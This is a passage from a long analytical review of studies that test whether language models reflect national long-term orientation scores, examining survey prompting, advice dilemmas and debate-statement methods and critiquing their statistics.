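When Wang and colleagues removed the answer options from 60 of their questions, ten per dimension, GPT-4 gave a balanced answer to five out of six. One exception was the question about job satisfaction and perks, which it gave a clearly long-term answer. A lean that appears when the model has to choose may therefore not show in much of what it writes.

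In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a sharper mismatch between self-ratings and behaviour in personality tests. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, rated itself 2 out of 5 for extraversion, but its written responses to a realistic situation scored 5.

The content of the options also matters. In the job question, the long-term option offers lasting satisfaction and good working conditions. A model could choose these without giving the future any special weight, because they are pleasant now as well as later. The wording may also make one option sound wiser. The choice doesn't show what the model would give up for a later reward, and it has little to do with thrift or national pride, which both count towards a VSM score. Dierking and colleagues make a similar point about CDEval as a whole, writing that a model's choice "does not yield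 a psychological profile or national culture score".

A score of 0.77 therefore means only that when GPT-4 had to choose between two answers it had written, it usually picked the one labelled long-term.

### What a shared lean can show about culture

The culture of a model's developers or of its training text does not seem to explain the lean. Models from Alibaba, Baidu, Google and Meta all lean the same way, although China's country score is well above that of the United States. Wang and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with a version trained on a further 120 gigabytes of Chinese text. The two differed on four of the six dimensions, but the extra text did not move the model across 0.5 on any of them.

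Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's overall profile was closer to the United States than to Germany or China. But on long-term orientation, its English score of 0.75 (75 on a 100-point scale) is very close to China's 77 and about 25 points above the American score. If the model's lean towards long-term orientation came from American culture, it should be much weaker.

CDEval's questions also have no human baseline, only the country scores. If, say, 85% of people in Cairo, Osaka and São Paulo would also choose lasting job satisfaction over perks, GPT-4 would be slightly more short-term than they are, despite scoring well above 0.5. GLOBE does provide human scores, and in writing both groups of models scored 0.8 to 0.9 points above the people of their own country. But the people rated survey statements while a jury scored the models' decisions, so the difference could come from the method.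 A fair test would give the same questions to people in several countries, including some at the short-term end.

The lean matters to users whatever its cause. If a model's advice resembles its choices on these tests, a woman who asks about her bonus without mentioning her country will probably hear more support for the evening course than for the family gathering. Switching from an American model to a Chinese one would probably not change that.

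## Whether models reproduce country scores on survey questions

A model that leans long-term by default could still adjust its answers correctly when told to answer as an Egyptian or a Japanese person. Researchers have tested this mostly with the Values Survey Module (VSM), because its formula converts a model's answers into scores on the same dimensions as the published country scores. The results for long-term orientation are poor. Most models answer differently for different countries, but the differences are often the reverse of those in the published scores, and a model that does well in one study can do badly in another.

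### From missing words to ChatGPT

The first tests predate chatbots. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein used three older models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) that predict a missing word in a sentence. They rewrote questions from the VSM and the World Values Survey as statements with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ____", which the model could fill with "important" or "unimportant". They tested 13 languages, most of them spoken mainly in one country. The models' answers varied by language, but according to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the variation did not match the survey results. Choenni and colleagues later repeated the experiment with another model and found only minor correlations with human data.

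In 2023, Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Values Survey Module with prompts that named a country, written first in English and then in that country's language. ChatGPT's answers matched American culture best, and prompting in the local language generally improved the match for other countries. In the same year, Masoud and colleagues compared three regions using their Cultural Alignment Test. These studies established the method, but they covered few countries, and all the models they tested are long out of date.

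### The pull towards the middle

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They told five American and five Chinese models to answer the VSM as "an average person" from each of 20 countries. They asked about each country in all 20 countries' main languages, so each model answered for Japan in Japanese, but also in Swahili and Turkish. They ran each combination three times.

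Averaged over the ten models, the scores for all 20 countries were close together and near the middle of nearly every dimension, whereas people's scores are much more spread out. Countries where people's scores are moderate therefore tend to have smaller average errors, which is why India's was the smallest of the 20.

Sukiennik and colleagues therefore proposed a "deviation ratio", which gives more credit for matching unusual countries:

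$$\text{Deviation ratio} = \frac{\text{average distance between the country's scores and the global average}}{\text{average distance between the model's scores and the country's scores}}$$

Suppose a country is 20 points from the global average on every dimension. A model that misses the country's scores by 10 points has a ratio of 2. Guessing the global average for every country would miss this one's scores by 20 points, giving a ratio of 1. A model with a ratio below 1 is therefore less accurate than that guess.

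The United States had the highest ratio, at 1.99, followed by Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), India and Spain (both 1.02), the Philippines (0.98), France (0.96), China (0.87), Iran (0.83) and Bangladesh (0.59).

Only the United States is far above 1, and 15 of the 20 countries are below it. For China, the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers. American and Chinese models alike fitted the United States better than China. (The paper's prose describes the top of the fraction as the distance of the *model's* scores from the average. But with answers this close to the middle, that version would give ratios near 0, so the printed formula is probably the one they used.)

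The ratio combines all six dimensions, so the American 1.99 doesn't show that models get American long-term orientation right. Sukiennik and colleagues name two dimensions that models match relatively well and three that they match badly, and long-term orientation is in neither group.

The models' scores may also cluster near the middle partly because of how they were calculated. Sukiennik and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100 but do not explain how. If they compressed the VSM formula's 520-point range for long-term orientation to 100 points, a model that correctly scored China 61 points above the United States would appear to show a gap of only 12. Averaging over ten models also hides differences, since one model's high score for a country can offset another's low one.

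### Eight models, six countries

Individual models' answers can differ much more between countries than these averages suggest. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A typical prompt was "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." They reworded the questions to match, so that a model rated how important thrift is in "the average person's private life" and how proud the average person is of their country.

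Each model completed 50 surveys for each of six countries and another 50 with no country named. Luther and Brown measured fit by adding up a model's distance from a country's published scores on all six dimensions. By that measure, naming the country improved the fit of seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the six countries fell from 1,037 to 792, while Llama 3.1's rose from 699 to 962.

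Their scores for long-term orientation alone show a different pattern. The table compares them with the published scores from the 2010 edition of Hofstede's data. The correlations are calculated from the scores shown.

| Model | Iran | United States | India | France | China | Japan | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published score** | **14** | **26** | **51** | **63** | **87** | **88** | |
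| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 1.6 | 52.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 54.5 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 18.8 | 56.5 | 36.6 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 52.6 | 7.7 | 38.1 | 56.0 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 16.5 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.8 | 30.7 | 54.7 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 34.5 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | −8.5 | 31.5 | 16.5 | 6.5 | 15.0 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 76.5 | 33.0 | 25.5 | 30.6 | 29.3 | 51.5 | −0.42 |
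| GPT-4.1 | 108.5 | 31.5 | 70.7 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 43.8 | −0.60 |
| **Average of the models** | **56.5** | **27.5** | **44.4** | **24.5** | **32.6** | **47.1** | **−0.24** |

No model reproduces the published scores well, and half of the correlations are negative. Iran has the lowest published score of the six countries but the highest average score from the models. China is one point below Japan in the published scores, but in the models' averages it is 14 points below Japan and only 5 above the United States. With only six countries, a correlation would have to be above about 0.8 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the negative correlations don't prove that a model has the order backwards, but there is also no sign that the models track differences between countries.

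Not all the models give moderate answers. GPT-4.1's scores span 77 points, slightly more than the 74 points between Iran and Japan in the published data. Yet GPT-4.1 gives the United States, France and China the same score.

Luther and Brown ran 50 surveys per country and set the models' randomness to its maximum to get varied answers. On this dimension, though, Llama 3.1 almost certainly gave the same four answers in all 50 surveys for a given country, which would make them no more informative than a single survey. If one simulated person in 50 had changed one answer by one point, the country's score would have changed by 0.5 or 0.8. But Llama's scores are all exactly what the formula gives when every average answer is a whole number. For example, its scores of 56.5 and 71.5 are 25 and 40 points above Luther and Brown's constant of 31.5, and a one-point difference in one bracket of the formula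 adds 25 or 40 points, depending on the bracket.

The level of the scores is also arbitrary. Because Hofstede's constant is unpublished, Luther and Brown chose one, 31.5, that put the midpoint between the highest and lowest model scores at 50. Their companion study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), used the same method with a slightly different set of models and got a constant of 44. With no country named, DeepSeek-V3 scored 16.5 in the first study and 29.0 in the second. This 12.5-point difference equals the difference between the constants, so the model probably answered the questions identically both times. But its distance from the American score of 26 was 9.5 points in the first study and 3 in the second. The choice of constant does not affect the correlations.

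### How pride lowers China's score

Luther and Brown attribute part of the failure on long-term orientation to a single question about national pride. The models' answers varied widely, and those for India and China indicated the most pride. Answering "very proud" (1) instead of "somewhat proud" (3) for the average Chinese person lowers China's score by 50 points, even if the model's other answers describe that person as thrifty and persistent.

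*LLMs and Cultural Values* found the same pattern with different wording and mostly different models. It used 332,640 answers to questions from the VSM and the World Values Survey, with each question repeated 12 times per model and condition, and it reports average answers to the individual VSM questions. The table gives the averages over the ten models when they answered in English as a person from each country. The last column is the score from the VSM formula without its constant.

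| Country | Published score | Service to a friend | Thrift | Pride | Persistence | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 14 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 1.36 | −19 |
| Arab countries | 23 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 1.23 | −21 |
| United States | 26 | 1.74 | 2.10 | 1.92 | 1.37 | −1 |
| Brazil | 44 | 1.35 | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.37 | −25 |
| Turkey | 46 | 1.27 | 1.76 | 1.51 | 1.38 | −16 |
| India | 51 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.20 | 1.22 | −5 |
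| Netherlands | 67 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 6 |
| Russia | 81 | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 1.33 | −2 |
| Germany | 83 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 17 |
| China | 87 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.21 | 1.14 | −2 |
| Japan | 88 | 1.58 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.23 | −1 |

India and China again have the strongest pride, at 1.20 and 1.21, and Germany has the weakest, at 2.24. China and Germany have nearly the same published score, but the models' answers put Germany 19 points higher. If the models had given the same pride answers for China as for Germany, China would have scored about 7 points above Germany.

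The models may not be wrong about pride. Hofstede's published data include scores for each dimension but not people's answers to individual questions, and the 2010 scores do not come from the 2013 questionnaire. A real Chinese sample might also express strong pride and score far below the published 87 on the 2013 formula. In that case, the models' answers would be accurate even though they don't reproduce the published score.

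However, pride does not explain all of the results. In Luther and Brown's study, India's average is only 7 points below its published score. Strong pride in India and China also cannot explain why Iran came first.

The pride question, which can distort a country's score the most, was also the one that models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* most often failed to answer. They either refused or replied without choosing a number.

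### What the other three questions add

Models tracked the published country scores better in *LLMs and Cultural Values* than in Luther and Brown's study. When the prompt named the country in English, the correlation between a model's scores and the published ones averaged 0.38 over the ten models. GPT-4o reached 0.82, Mistral Large 0.75 and DeepSeek-V3 0.61. Llama 3.1, Qwen and GPT-4 were within 0.06 of zero. With 11 countries, a correlation above about 0.6 is unlikely to arise by chance in a single test, but the highest of ten correlations somewhat overstates how well that model tracks the scores.

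Averaging the ten models' answers first, as in the table above, raises the correlation to 0.67, because different models make different mistakes and some of these cancel out. This suggests that the models contain some information about how countries differ on this dimension. But a person asking for advice normally consults only one model.

Most of this tracking comes from the question about doing a service to a friend. The models rated favours as more important when they answered for Arab countries and Iran than when they answered for Germany or the Netherlands, and these ratings correlate with the published scores at 0.55 in the direction the formula implies. The other three questions correlate much more weakly, at 0.23 for pride, 0.17 for thrift and 0.12 for persistence. The models' long-term orientation scores therefore seem to reflect mainly where favours for friends matter less, and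 they hardly distinguish countries where people save from countries where people spend.

Many scores in the table are close to the middle, apparently because the models strongly endorsed favours, thrift, pride and persistence, with average ratings between 1.3 and 1.8. Each pole has two of these four questions, so the endorsements largely cancel out. The models' scores cover 42 points, compared with 74 for the published scores of the same countries.

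A question from the World Values Survey makes it harder to agree with everything. It lists 11 qualities that children can learn at home and lets respondents choose at most five. The list includes "thrift" and "determination, perseverance", the two long-term qualities that Minkov and Hofstede used to rebuild the dimension. People's answers to this question are available, so models can be compared with people directly, which the VSM does not allow. The percentages for models combine three kinds of prompt: English with the country named, the local language with the country named, and the local language alone.

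| | Thrift, people | Thrift, models | Determination, people | Determination, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 44% | 3% | 63% | 61% |
| Iran | 26% | 5% | 57% | 49% |
| United States | 27% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Germany | 37% | 3% | 34% | 93% |
| Netherlands | 30% | 1% | 24% | 90% |
| China | 40% | 7% | 22% | 91% |
| **All 11 countries** | **33%** | **3%** | **35%** | **74%** |

The models rated thrift very important on its own, but almost never chose it when they had to pick from a list of qualities. Thrift's position as seventh on the list may have contributed, although the models chose determination, which comes eighth, three times out of four.

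Across the 11 countries, the models' percentages for determination correlate negatively with people's, at −0.53. Iranians choose determination more than twice as often as Chinese people do, but the models chose it nearly twice as often for China as for Iran. For thrift the correlation is 0.43, so the models weakly reflect the real pattern, even though they never chose thrift more than 7% of the time.

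The models' more serious failure is that their answers almost entirely omit thrift. In these 11 countries, the share of people who choose thrift correlates with the published long-term orientation score at 0.77, while the share who choose determination is almost unrelated to it (0.07). Knowing where parents value thrift would therefore be enough to describe most of the differences in long-term orientation between these countries.

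*LLMs and Cultural Values* excludes both qualities from its correlation analysis because answers to this question varied too little. It uses 23 other World Values Survey questions, mostly about religion, economics, science and personal morality. On those questions, the models' answers were closest to those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, almost regardless of which country the prompt named. When the models were prompted in English to answer as an Indian person, India was the second-worst match for their answers among the 11 countries.

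### Naming the country or changing the language

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, prompts that named the country in English tracked long-term orientation best, with an average correlation of 0.38. Naming the country in the local language lowered the correlation to 0.23, and using the local language without naming the country gave 0.14.

The models' answers for a country sometimes depended on the language of the prompt. When speaking for a Brazilian, they rated thrift at 2.16 in English, the least important of any country, and at 1.12 in Portuguese, the most important of any country. That difference alone changes the long-term orientation score by about 42 points, more than the published gap between Brazil and Russia. When speaking for a Turk, the models agreed in English that persistence brings results but tended to disagree in Turkish, where their answers averaged more than 4, compared with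 below 2 in nearly every other language. Their answers to some other agree-or-disagree questions were also odd in Turkish, so the models may have misread the scale or the translation may have been faulty.

Luther and Brown's companion study compared the two methods more closely for the United States and China. Six models, five of them also in the larger study, completed 20 surveys in each of six conditions. The table gives their average long-term orientation scores.

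| | No country named | As an American | As a Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 51.7 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| Asked in Chinese | 75.3 | 67.8 | 58.5 |

Changing the prompt's language appears at first to move scores in the right direction, since China's published score is much higher than that of the United States. When the prompt named no country, switching from English to Chinese raised the score by almost 24 points, and it did so in five of the six models. But naming China in an English prompt raised no model's score and lowered five.

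But asking in Chinese also raised the score for Americans, by 30 points. Five of the six models described Americans as more long-term oriented than Chinese people when the question was in Chinese. Only GPT-5 put the two in the right order, with 60 for Americans and 96 for Chinese people. Something in the Chinese wording seems to raise the score whoever the answer is about. If the language only brought out Chinese values, naming the United States in the prompt should have brought the score back down towards the American level.

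The effect of Chinese is also inconsistent across studies. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models scored about 13 points lower in Chinese than in English when the prompt asked only for a human perspective. Both studies tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. One study asked about the respondent's own life and the other about the average person's, a difference in wording that may have been enough to reverse the effect.

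Results for all six dimensions combined would not reveal this. In Luther and Brown's companion study, naming China in English reduced the six models' total distance from China's scores from 1,350 to 948, while switching to Chinese reduced it only to 1,145. A developer who relied on these totals would name the country in English, even though doing so moved the models away from China's score on long-term orientation. Sukiennik and colleagues also concluded that English prompts gave the best fit on average across all dimensions combined.

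### Do models track long-term orientation?

*LLMs and Cultural Values* found that models' scores modestly track countries' published scores, while Luther and Brown found no tracking. The choice of countries does not explain the disagreement. For the five countries in both studies (Iran, the United States, India, China and Japan), the models' average scores correlate with the published scores at 0.64 in *LLMs and Cultural Values* and at −0.20 in Luther and Brown's larger study. DeepSeek-V3's scores correlate at 0.61 across all the countries in the first study and at −0.38 across all those in the second.

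Iran accounts for much of the difference. It correctly has the lowest of the five scores in one study, but it has the highest in the other. The wording of the questions may explain this. When a model answers as an Iranian, its responses may include warm statements about friends and country, which belong to the short-term pole. A model asked to describe the average Iranian may instead emphasize economic hardship, presenting thrift as a necessity and pride as lower. This is speculation, but the effect would resemble the gap between GLOBE's two kinds of question, where managers' descriptions of their society differed sharply from what they wanted for it.

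There is some evidence that models can reproduce country differences, particularly GPT-4o and Mistral Large, but it comes mainly from answers about friendship. Even this modest tracking can disappear when the wording changes from "you" to "the average person", so neither result describes a stable property of the models.

All of these results concern superseded models. *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran its tests between November 2024 and April 2025, and Sukiennik and colleagues used models of about the same age. The newest models in Luther and Brown's studies, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025. Current models may do better, but the older results give little reason to expect that from general progress alone. OpenAI's models went from 0.38 (GPT-3.5) to −0.02 (GPT-4) to 0.82 (GPT-4o) in one study, and from 0.25 (GPT-4) to −0.60 (GPT-4.1) to −0.42 (GPT-5) in the other. For now, a developer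 who needs a model to reflect a country's long-term orientation cannot assume that naming the country is enough, and would have to test that model with more than one wording.

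## Whether advice and free-form answers follow national values

People usually ask chatbots what to do about a problem, not how important thrift is. A model that does badly on surveys could still give suitably different advice to an Iranian and a Japanese user. In the main test of this, five models from around 2024 mostly recommended the long-term option, whatever the country. Two other studies, of models' opinions on public debates and of questions models made up, provide much weaker evidence about long-term orientation.

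### Fifty dilemmas for 36 countries

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 dilemmas for each of five Hofstede dimensions (all except indulgence). Each dilemma ended with two options, one for each pole of the dimension, and an instruction to "choose a side, don't offer both sides". For long-term orientation, the researchers wrote the first ten dilemmas themselves, used GPT-3.5 to produce the other 40 and checked them all by hand. They also ran five paraphrases of each dilemma.

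The researchers introduced the country in two ways. In the persona version, the model answered in English while "imagining that you are proudly and thoroughly from the country of" Georgia, for example. In the translated version, software translated the dilemma into one of 36 languages, and the prompt named no country. They left out Spanish and Arabic because so many countries share them. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the two approaches on interpersonal dilemmas with eight models and found that they lead to different advice.

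More than 80% of the answers favored the long-term side, in all languages and with both methods. Even countries with low long-term orientation scores, such as Georgia (24), Mongolia (39) and Sri Lanka (45), mostly got long-term advice. This is more surprising because every persona prompt included an instruction to be proud, and national pride belongs to the short-term end of the scale. GPT-4 had also chosen the long-term option about three times out of four on CDEval, where the prompt named no country, so its default tendency toward long-term answers seems to have persisted despite the country prompts.

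The correlations in the table compare each country's score with the model's long-term advice for that country. The accuracies measure how well that advice separates long-term-oriented countries from short-term-oriented ones.

| Model | Correlation, personas | Correlation, translated | Accuracy, personas | Accuracy, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
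| Command R+ | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemma | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

All ten correlations are close to zero, and six are negative. The country scores match The Culture Factor's October 2023 edition, in which Germany scores 57 and Russia 58. In the 2010 edition, Germany scores 83 and Russia 81, so the correlations might differ somewhat with the older scores.

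The paper's claims about statistical significance conflict. Kharchenko and colleagues write that only one combination of model, dimension and method gave a significant correlation, and that it was for individualism. But their table marks seven of the ten correlations for long-term orientation as significant, including GPT-4's −0.03. With 36 countries, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.33 to be significant. The researchers probably counted every answer as a separate data point. Fifty dilemmas, five paraphrases and 36 countries make 9,000 answers, and the marks for both GPT models fit that number. If so, the marks are meaningless as evidence about countries, because the 250 answers for Georgia all represent one country.

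The reported correlations may also be weaker than the true ones. If Kharchenko and colleagues correlated country scores with single answers, each either long-term or short-term, even a model that tracked countries perfectly would get a low correlation. Suppose half the countries score 30 and half score 70, and a model gives long-term advice 80% of the time to the first half and 95% of the time to the second. The correlation is 1 across countries but only 0.23 across single answers. However, the true negative correlations would then be stronger too, and the same method produced correlations of up to 0.48 for individualism, so it can detect tracking where it exists.

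Kharchenko and colleagues nevertheless report some sensitivity to country, writing that countries expected to favour the long-term pole "respond accordingly more often" than short-term countries do. This may only reflect a general lean toward long-term advice. A model that ignored the country and gave everyone long-term advice would produce the same pattern, because every answer for Japan would match Japan's long-term pole and no answer for Georgia would match Georgia's short-term one.

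### Sorting countries without fitting the advice

In principle, a model can sort countries correctly and still give many of them unsuitable advice. Suppose a model recommends the long-term option to Japanese users 95% of the time and to Georgian users 85% of the time. A researcher who sets the cutoff at 90% would classify both countries correctly, but Georgian users would still usually get advice that poorly suits a country with a long-term orientation score of 24.

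Kharchenko and colleagues conclude from their accuracies that models can tell which countries have which values but don't consistently use this knowledge when giving advice. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) cite the study for the same point in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, writing that a model might know of a difference in norms and still not apply it sufficiently.

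For long-term orientation, the accuracies are too low to support the first half of that conclusion. Of the 36 countries, 21 score above 50 and the United States scores exactly 50. Calling every country long-term would therefore give an accuracy of 0.58, or 0.61 if the United States counts as long-term. With personas, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored 0.58, and Llama 3 and Gemma scored 0.61. Only Command R+ did better, with about two more countries right.

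The accuracies for translated prompts are higher, but they may be due in large part to chance. Kharchenko and colleagues report each model's "highest" accuracy, which suggests that they tried several dividing lines and kept the best. Doing so would raise the accuracy of random answers too. The figures are all multiples of 1/34, so two languages seem to be missing. If 20 of the remaining 34 countries are long-term oriented, a model that answered at random would reach 0.68 about one time in five and 0.71 about one time in ten. GPT-4 reached 0.68 with translated prompts even though its correlation there was −0.13, the most negative of all.

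The split at 50 is also rather arbitrary. Eleven of the 36 countries score between 47 and 53, so a model gets credit for putting India (51) and Poland (49) on opposite sides, even though a two-point difference is unlikely to matter to users.

The accuracies also appear to come from the same advice as the correlations. To show that the model knows national values but fails to apply them, researchers would have to ask it separately which pole Georgians favour, then check whether its advice to Georgians matches its answer. The model's knowledge may well be faulty. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models estimate everyday American norms better than most Americans in the study did. As its title suggests, though, models are less accurate about how norms differ between societies.

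Health advice provides better evidence that models have trouble applying norms. *CCBENCH* (2026) used health questions that signalled the user's cultural norms only indirectly. When the conversation provided context, GPT-5.2's answers respected norms about what to avoid in 51.7% of cases, but followed norms that called for doing something in only 6.5%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the model applies norms, because an answer can respect an avoidance norm by accident, just by leaving something out. If her family's expectations matter most to the woman with the bonus, the model would have to recommend the gathering, which is the harder kind of adaptation.

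Newer models also change their advice when they learn the user's country, though it is unclear whether they change it in the right way. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas that ended with "What should I do?" and offered no fixed options. In one, similar to the bonus dilemma, the user must choose between the community's yearly religious event and a chance to present work far away. Jeripity Venkata scores the advice for individualism, autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation but not for long-term orientation, although advice to go and present the work could equally count as long-term.

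Two other models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average rating was 4.23 when the prompt was in English and named no country. When the user added a sentence such as "I am from India", the average fell to 3.71, with 3.05 for Indians and 4.40 for Germans. But the correlation between the ratings and World Values Survey data was between 0.37 and 0.42 for each model, which could easily be chance with ten countries. The rating models also knew which country each user came from, so they may have scored similar advice differently for an Indian and a German.

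### American and Chinese models on public debates

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, report a much more positive result. They compared two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) with two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) without naming a country in the prompt. They found that the two groups differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions. Because the study tested the models' default leanings, even a clear result would not show that a model can adapt to its user's country.

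The statements came from Kialo, a website for structured debates. In both English and Chinese, all four models judged whether each statement was relevant to a dimension and rated, from −2 to +2, which pole someone who agreed with it would favour. For example, agreeing that governments should push for 100% renewable energy counts as +2 for long-term orientation, and disagreeing counts as −2. The same four models then listed arguments for and against each statement and said whether they agreed with it.

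Only 24 of the 281 statements concern long-term orientation. Four people checked a sample of 81 labels across all dimensions, of which probably only about five were for long-term orientation. On this dimension, their combined scores differed from the models' by just 0.33 points on average. The paper's list of definitions also puts immediate gratification at the positive end of this dimension, which contradicts the renewable energy example. Support for renewable energy may reflect a model's politics more than any view about thrift or tradition.

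The chart behind the main result uses only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose both groups judge 24 statements and agree on 20, taking the long-term side on 16 of these. On the other four, the Chinese models take the long-term side three times and the American models once. The chart would include only those four statements, but across all 24, the Chinese models take the long-term side 19 times and the American models 17 times.

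| | Chinese models | American models | Gap on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 24 statements | 0.58 | 0.42 | |
| The same, rescaled to 0–100 | 65 | 60 | about 4 |
| Average over the 4 disputed statements | 0.50 | −0.50 | |
| The same, rescaled to 0–100 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 25 |

Dropping the shared answers makes the gap six times as large. It also moves the American models to the short-term side, although they favoured the long-term side on 17 of the 24 statements. This happens because agreeing and disagreeing have opposite scores, so on disputed statements one group's average is always the negative of the other's. The chart therefore cannot show that both groups lean the same way.

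Negru and colleagues also report averages over all the statements, which show no clear difference between American and Chinese models on long-term orientation. The group averages below are calculated from their figures.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| **American average** | **0.64** | **0.91** |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
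| Qwen 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| **Chinese average** | **0.64** | **0.86** |

All four models lean towards the long-term pole in both languages. In English, the American and Chinese models have the same average score, and in Chinese the American models score slightly higher. Negru and colleagues compared the American models' answers in English with the Chinese models' answers in Chinese. The Chinese models score higher only in that comparison, because switching to Chinese raised the score of every model except DeepSeek-R1. On this dimension, the difference that Negru and colleagues attribute to the models' countries of origin is therefore a difference between English and Chinese prompts.

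The language effect might be real. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that even generic requests for advice get culturally different answers in different languages. But Negru and colleagues used Google Translate and had no Chinese speaker check the results. With so few statements, a handful of reversed answers could produce the gap between 0.64 and 0.86.

### What people and models are curious about

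*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared the questions people and models ask, rather than their answers. The human questions came from Yahoo! Answers, a website where people posted questions for strangers, and covered 16 topics and 18 countries. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote ten questions per topic as a person from each country. For example, a person in Singapore asked whether the coronavirus or climate change was more dangerous, while Llama 3, writing as a Singaporean, asked about the impact of globalization on local traditions.

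The researchers scored long-term orientation with software that counts words in set categories, checking whether a country's questions were more about the future or about the past and present. They expected East Asian countries to score highest, European countries in the middle, and English-speaking and Latin American countries lowest.

The human questions did not show this pattern. Vietnam scored highest, as one might expect of an Asian country, but other Asian countries scored low, sometimes below Western ones. The models' questions showed no clear pattern either, but this does not show that the models failed to reflect human values, because the human data had no pattern to match.

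Small samples and machine translation are likely reasons for the unclear human results. Vietnam's top position rests on only 52 questions, compared with 570 from the United Kingdom. If those 52 questions average ten words, a few extra uses of "will" could change the ranking. Software translated the questions into English before the count. Vietnamese and Chinese verbs have no tense, so the software often had to choose one, and that choice could affect how future-oriented a question looked.

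Word counts are a poor measure of long-term orientation. Counting words about the future would miss "How can I spend less on food?", which is about thrift, and would include "Will it rain at the festival?", which isn't about saving or persistence. Dierking and colleagues warn in their instructions for scoring free-form answers that "merely mentioning the future, or the past, is not the axis". A scorer has to judge whether the answer puts later results ahead of present benefits and obligations.

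Borah and colleagues found that the style of questions, such as how ambiguous or open-ended they are, varies less between countries for models than for people (standard deviation 0.029 versus 0.079). Some of the human variation is probably noise from countries with few questions, but the result is consistent with the narrow range of advice in Kharchenko and colleagues' study.

### Advice compared with surveys

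Advice is closer than a survey rating to what users get, and it often shows how a model used the country it was given. When Command R+ recommended an open-plan office as a Japanese person, it sometimes connected the idea with traditional Japanese values and sometimes only stated its nationality. Gemma never mentioned the country. Llama 3's Russian personas said "comrade" in most of their answers, and Command R+ told one Russian to give up American social media and drink vodka with friends. A survey score could not show that a model's idea of a country consists largely of stereotypes.

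Free-form answers also allow compromise. Karinshak and colleagues asked whether a professor should give bonus points to students who fill in a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students do. Qwen combined the two, giving points to everyone if 75% took part and otherwise only to those who did. Similarly, a model might tell the woman to take a cheaper course and host a smaller gathering.

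Kharchenko and colleagues told models to choose a side, which ruled out neutral answers, so their 80% figure may overstate how one-sided ordinary advice would be. When Wang and colleagues removed the options from a few CDEval questions, GPT-4 favoured neither pole in most of its answers. According to *GYROval* (2026), forced choices systematically change models' answers, though some studies find that they weaken cultural differences and others find little change.

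The cause of a result is easier to find with a survey than with requests for advice. Luther and Brown could trace part of China's low score to the VSM's separate question about national pride. A high rate of long-term advice could come from a high regard for saving, little interest in tradition or a preference for whichever option sounds more sensible, and the rate alone does not show which.

Kharchenko and colleagues could compare the models' choices only with country scores, whereas some survey questions also come with human answers. Wang and colleagues had the same limitation with CDEval.

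Finally, a rater has to judge which pole a paragraph of advice expresses, whereas a survey answer is already a number. In Jeripity Venkata's study, two models rated the same 840 answers using the same instructions, but their scores correlated at only 0.58. A small difference between two countries' advice may therefore depend on which rater scores it.

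## Whether long-term orientation is the same as patience

Patience and long-term orientation are only loosely related across countries. Economists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The Values Survey Module (VSM) has no such question. Its measure of long-term orientation combines thrift, persistence, favours and national pride, which are much harder to test than a choice between two sums of money.

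### What later money is worth today

Time preference is how much less a reward is worth to someone because it comes later. Suppose a man can have $100 now or $140 in a year. In the exponential model, money loses the same percentage of its value for every year of delay:

$$V = \frac{A}{(1+r)^{D}}$$

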